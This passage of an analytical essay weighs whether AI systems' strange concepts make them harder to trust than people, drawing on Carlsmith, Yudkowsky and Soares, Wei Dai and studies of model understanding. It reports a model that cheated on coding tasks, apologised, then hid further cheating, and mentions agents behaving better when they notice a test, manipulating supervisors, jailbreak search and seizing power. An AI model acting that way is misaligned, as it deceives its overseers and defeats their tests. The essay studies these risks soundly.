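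Altered pictures are a harder case, because the faint patterns that mislead a network are also useful to it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) conclude that the network responds consistently, but by an alien process. They compare its errors to optical illusions, which we don't treat as proof that people lack intelligence.

If they are right that the process is consistent, Krueger's argument is weaker than it looks. People could study a consistent rule, even a very odd one, and learn where it differs from their own. A system with no stable rule would be much harder to predict.

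### What a passed exam shows

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes Krueger's point about the bar exam. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but it works on people because they misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

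Let *f* be one way of interpreting a concept, which sorts examples into valid and invalid, and let *f\** be the correct way. Let *F<sub>h</sub>* be all the interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions *S* is a good exam, or "keystone", if

$$f\in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Any person who answers every question in *S* correctly must interpret the concept correctly in every case. But this guarantee covers only interpretations that people have, so a model with some other interpretation could answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong about other examples.

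To see whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time, and the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They got 40% of the tasks wrong when they had to write or edit an example, and a little over a quarter wrong when they had to say whether an example was valid, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues think that the models' concepts are often incoherent as well as wrong, which would make their errors harder to predict.

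The rhyme failure may be partly perceptual, since a model reads tokens and never hears the words, but that can't explain the failures in game theory. A more serious problem is the assumption that a person who can clearly define a concept can also use it. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a story, so some of the gap between defining and using a concept might appear in people too. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do much better.

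Even so, the reasoning about exams supports Krueger. Unless we know that a system's misunderstandings resemble ours, we can infer less from its score on a test designed for people than from a person's identical score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw a similar lesson, that an excellent score on one test doesn't show broad ability and one bizarre error doesn't show a lack of it.

### Edge cases as evidence of strange drives

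Yudkowsky and Soares are more concerned with what AIs want than with what they understand. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that an AI that deeply wants to help people would look the same in ordinary use as one with odd drives that happen to make it helpful under those conditions. They compare the second AI to prehistoric humans, who were good at passing on their genes but whose descendants invented birth control. They say that telling the two AIs apart requires looking at strange and high-pressure situations.

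Yudkowsky and Soares cite one user's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, apologised when caught, and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. They also describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walling Minecraft players into a small box to protect them, and ChatGPT encouraging some users' delusions, although it would say this was harmful if asked in the abstract. They concede that ChatGPT may lose access to this knowledge late in a long conversation, but think it more likely that its training produced a mixture of aims too strange for anyone to guess.

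They also cite jailbreaks as a sign that strange behavior is always close to emerging. Jailbreaks seem weaker evidence of strange drives than the other cases, because a jailbroken model is usually doing what its user asked. A jailbreak shows that the model's refusals have gaps, and perhaps that it is too eager to help, but not that it has a hidden aim. A model that kept cheating after apologizing comes closer to being evidence of one.

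*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* argues that rare failures are not reassuring. A more intelligent AI would have options that no human or AI has had before, so it would constantly be in situations unlike its training. Behaviour that looks like a rare exception today could then become normal, just as nearly all the food in a modern shop is normal to us but would have been an extreme case to our distant ancestors.

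### Carlsmith's cat classifier

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay and says he speaks only for himself. He notes that image classifiers make errors people don't but can still be reliable enough at finding cats in new photographs. Similarly, a safe AI could fail to match human judgment on some possible inputs, as long as it behaved safely on the dangerous inputs it actually met.

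He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. Whether the second AI is dangerous depends on where the two concepts differ. Human concepts of honesty also differ. Bob and Sally may disagree about far-fetched examples, but that doesn't mean Bob would lie in an unusual situation where Sally would be honest.

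Carlsmith also doubts that AIs are as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Models learn early from human text what people mean by words like "honesty", so such concepts are more likely to shape their motives. When models have behaved badly, they have mostly pursued aims that people can recognise, such as finishing the task. He complains that some pessimists count bad behaviour in new situations as evidence but ignore good behaviour. One reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had expected good behaviour at this stage anyway, so it gives them little reason to change their minds. That reply is partly fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares then need a reason to think that an AI with ordinary motives would rarely cheat, because people with ordinary motives often do.

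He thinks the leap into unfamiliar situations could be smaller than they fear. Developers might increase an AI's abilities only where it cannot do serious harm, and test it at its new level before giving it more important work. They might also keep training it on the tasks it is doing.

His strongest argument is that recognising an unusual picture of a cat is easier than creating the most cat-like picture possible, because searching for the maximum pushes the concept to its limits. An AI that has to recognise and reject forbidden actions is doing something closer to recognising the cat, so a slightly odd concept of what is forbidden might be good enough.

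Carlsmith's argument works well for accidents but much less well for attacks. Nobody searches through all possible photographs for one that will fool a phone's photo album. But an attacker who keeps rewording a harmful request is searching for the limits of the model's concept of harm. "The inputs it will actually meet" then include the worst ones the attacker can find, so the easier task becomes the harder one. Carlsmith's essay is mainly about whether an AI would go wrong by itself, so this is more a limit on how far his argument applies to jailbreaks than an error in it.

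He concedes that alien concepts make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new cases. He also concedes that relying on AIs smarter than us, with strange drives, to reject chances to seize power "seems extremely dangerous". He thinks it might work, but that we should try very hard not to depend on it.

### How often, how predictably and at whose choice

Much of this disagreement becomes clearer when one separates how often a system fails, whether its supervisors can foresee the failures, and who can cause them on purpose.

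An AI's failure rate can be easier to estimate than a person's. An agent that failed on one task in a thousand would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, so a flawless run of that length is good evidence that the true rate is lower. No employer could test a job applicant so thoroughly. As Krueger says, each of an AI's successes may be weaker evidence than a person's, but an AI can be tested on far more tasks. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the agent doesn't behave better because it has noticed the test.

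A low failure rate is less useful if people can't predict where the failures will occur. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people form these expectations. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The study used nearly 19,000 of these judgments to predict which questions people would trust various models to answer. Larger models did better on those questions when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, larger ones such as GPT-4 could do worse, because people who had seen a few good answers became overconfident.

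Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a more capable model can do worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this and asks it nothing else. Another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it do multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics, and asks it all three kinds of question in equal numbers. The more capable model gets a third of its questions wrong, and the less capable one gets none wrong. The second user's assumption would have been sensible about a human mathematician. The study used models that are now old and questions from ordinary benchmarks rather than from attackers, but the example shows why predictability is valuable in its own right.

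People have some idea of how machines go wrong. In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, participants did better than chance at guessing a network's wrong labels, though Dujmović and colleagues dispute how much that shows. But those participants knew the pictures were odd and only had to guess the label. A supervisor has the harder job of knowing which ordinary-looking input will make the system fail.

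People are also poor at foreseeing human failures. Psychiatrists did not foresee how Milgram's volunteers would behave, and nurses misjudged how they would respond to Hofling's telephone order. But people have long experience of misjudging each other. Companies require a second signature on large payments, for example, because employees have already fallen for calls from fake chief executives. Nobody has had as long to learn how AI agents fail, and the agents change every few months. Part of the unpredictability that Krueger describes may therefore come from unfamiliarity, which can fade with time if the systems stay the same long enough.

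Whether someone can cause a failure on purpose is a separate question from how often it happens by chance. Large rings of stones are so rare in ordinary Go that KataGo could play for years without losing to one, but anyone who has learned the trick can beat it. Its excellent record would be accurate about past games but nearly useless for predicting a game against someone who knows the trick. Humans have weaknesses of this kind too, though an attacker can't practise on identical copies of a person.

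Although it is no reason to expect more failures, an unfamiliar way of failing matters because supervisors are less likely to have a safeguard in place when an attacker finds the weakness. This is a minor drawback for an AI that sorts holiday photographs, but a good reason to demand more than a record without failures from one that reads strangers' emails and can send money.

### If the human standard is unsafe too

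Krueger finds AIs harder to trust than people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that human values may give sensible answers only under familiar conditions, which would make people a poor standard. He had previously thought that people have something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning led him to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small range of conditions and badly outside it.

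On this view, even an AI that faithfully did what people wanted could be dangerous. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt. In trying to learn what they most want, it could also end up searching for exactly the options that their values lead them to misjudge.

Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation, where he thought the attacker has a built-in advantage. An AI can learn to persuade by trial and error because it is easy to measure whether a target has accepted an idea. An AI that defends people has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define that difference. Someone could block all outside messages, but would then lose the conversations that might improve their values.

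In the discussion that followed, one researcher objected that people can stop and think. He said explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas altered pictures fool a classifier even though they are extremely close to the pictures it was trained on. This is a strong reply to the idea of a tiny safe region, and it fits the evidence from images, where the smallest changes fooled a network most of the time but only slightly shifted people's choices.

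Dai accepted part of this. He said that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. He thought this might protect people from one another much of the time, though he cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where it fails. Sometimes intuition and reasoning are wrong in the same direction, or one is so confident that it overrides the other. He doubted that the check would hold against a much more powerful search, and it isn't obvious what a person should do once confused.

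Another commenter argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values misfire, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, their full values were never fooled. But people often identify these situations too late, as romance fraud victims do when they recognize the fraud only after losing their money.

If Dai is right, Krueger's conclusion can still be true, but it is less useful, because a person who is easier to trust than an AI may still not be safe to put in charge. This matters most when people supervise AIs, since an attacker, or the AI itself, may learn to exploit the supervisor's judgment.

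Dai's remark about cross-checking also suggests a use for unfamiliar failures. He wondered whether anyone had tried cross-checking in machine learning, and the researcher answered that combining several neural networks mostly doesn't help, because a picture that fools one tends to fool the others. Checks work best when the checkers make different mistakes. A person would dismiss a line of gibberish that could make a model comply, and a model is harder to rush than a frightened manager on the phone. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, people avoided more tricks when supervising a shopping agent than when working alone. But a consistent false story can deceive both people and models.
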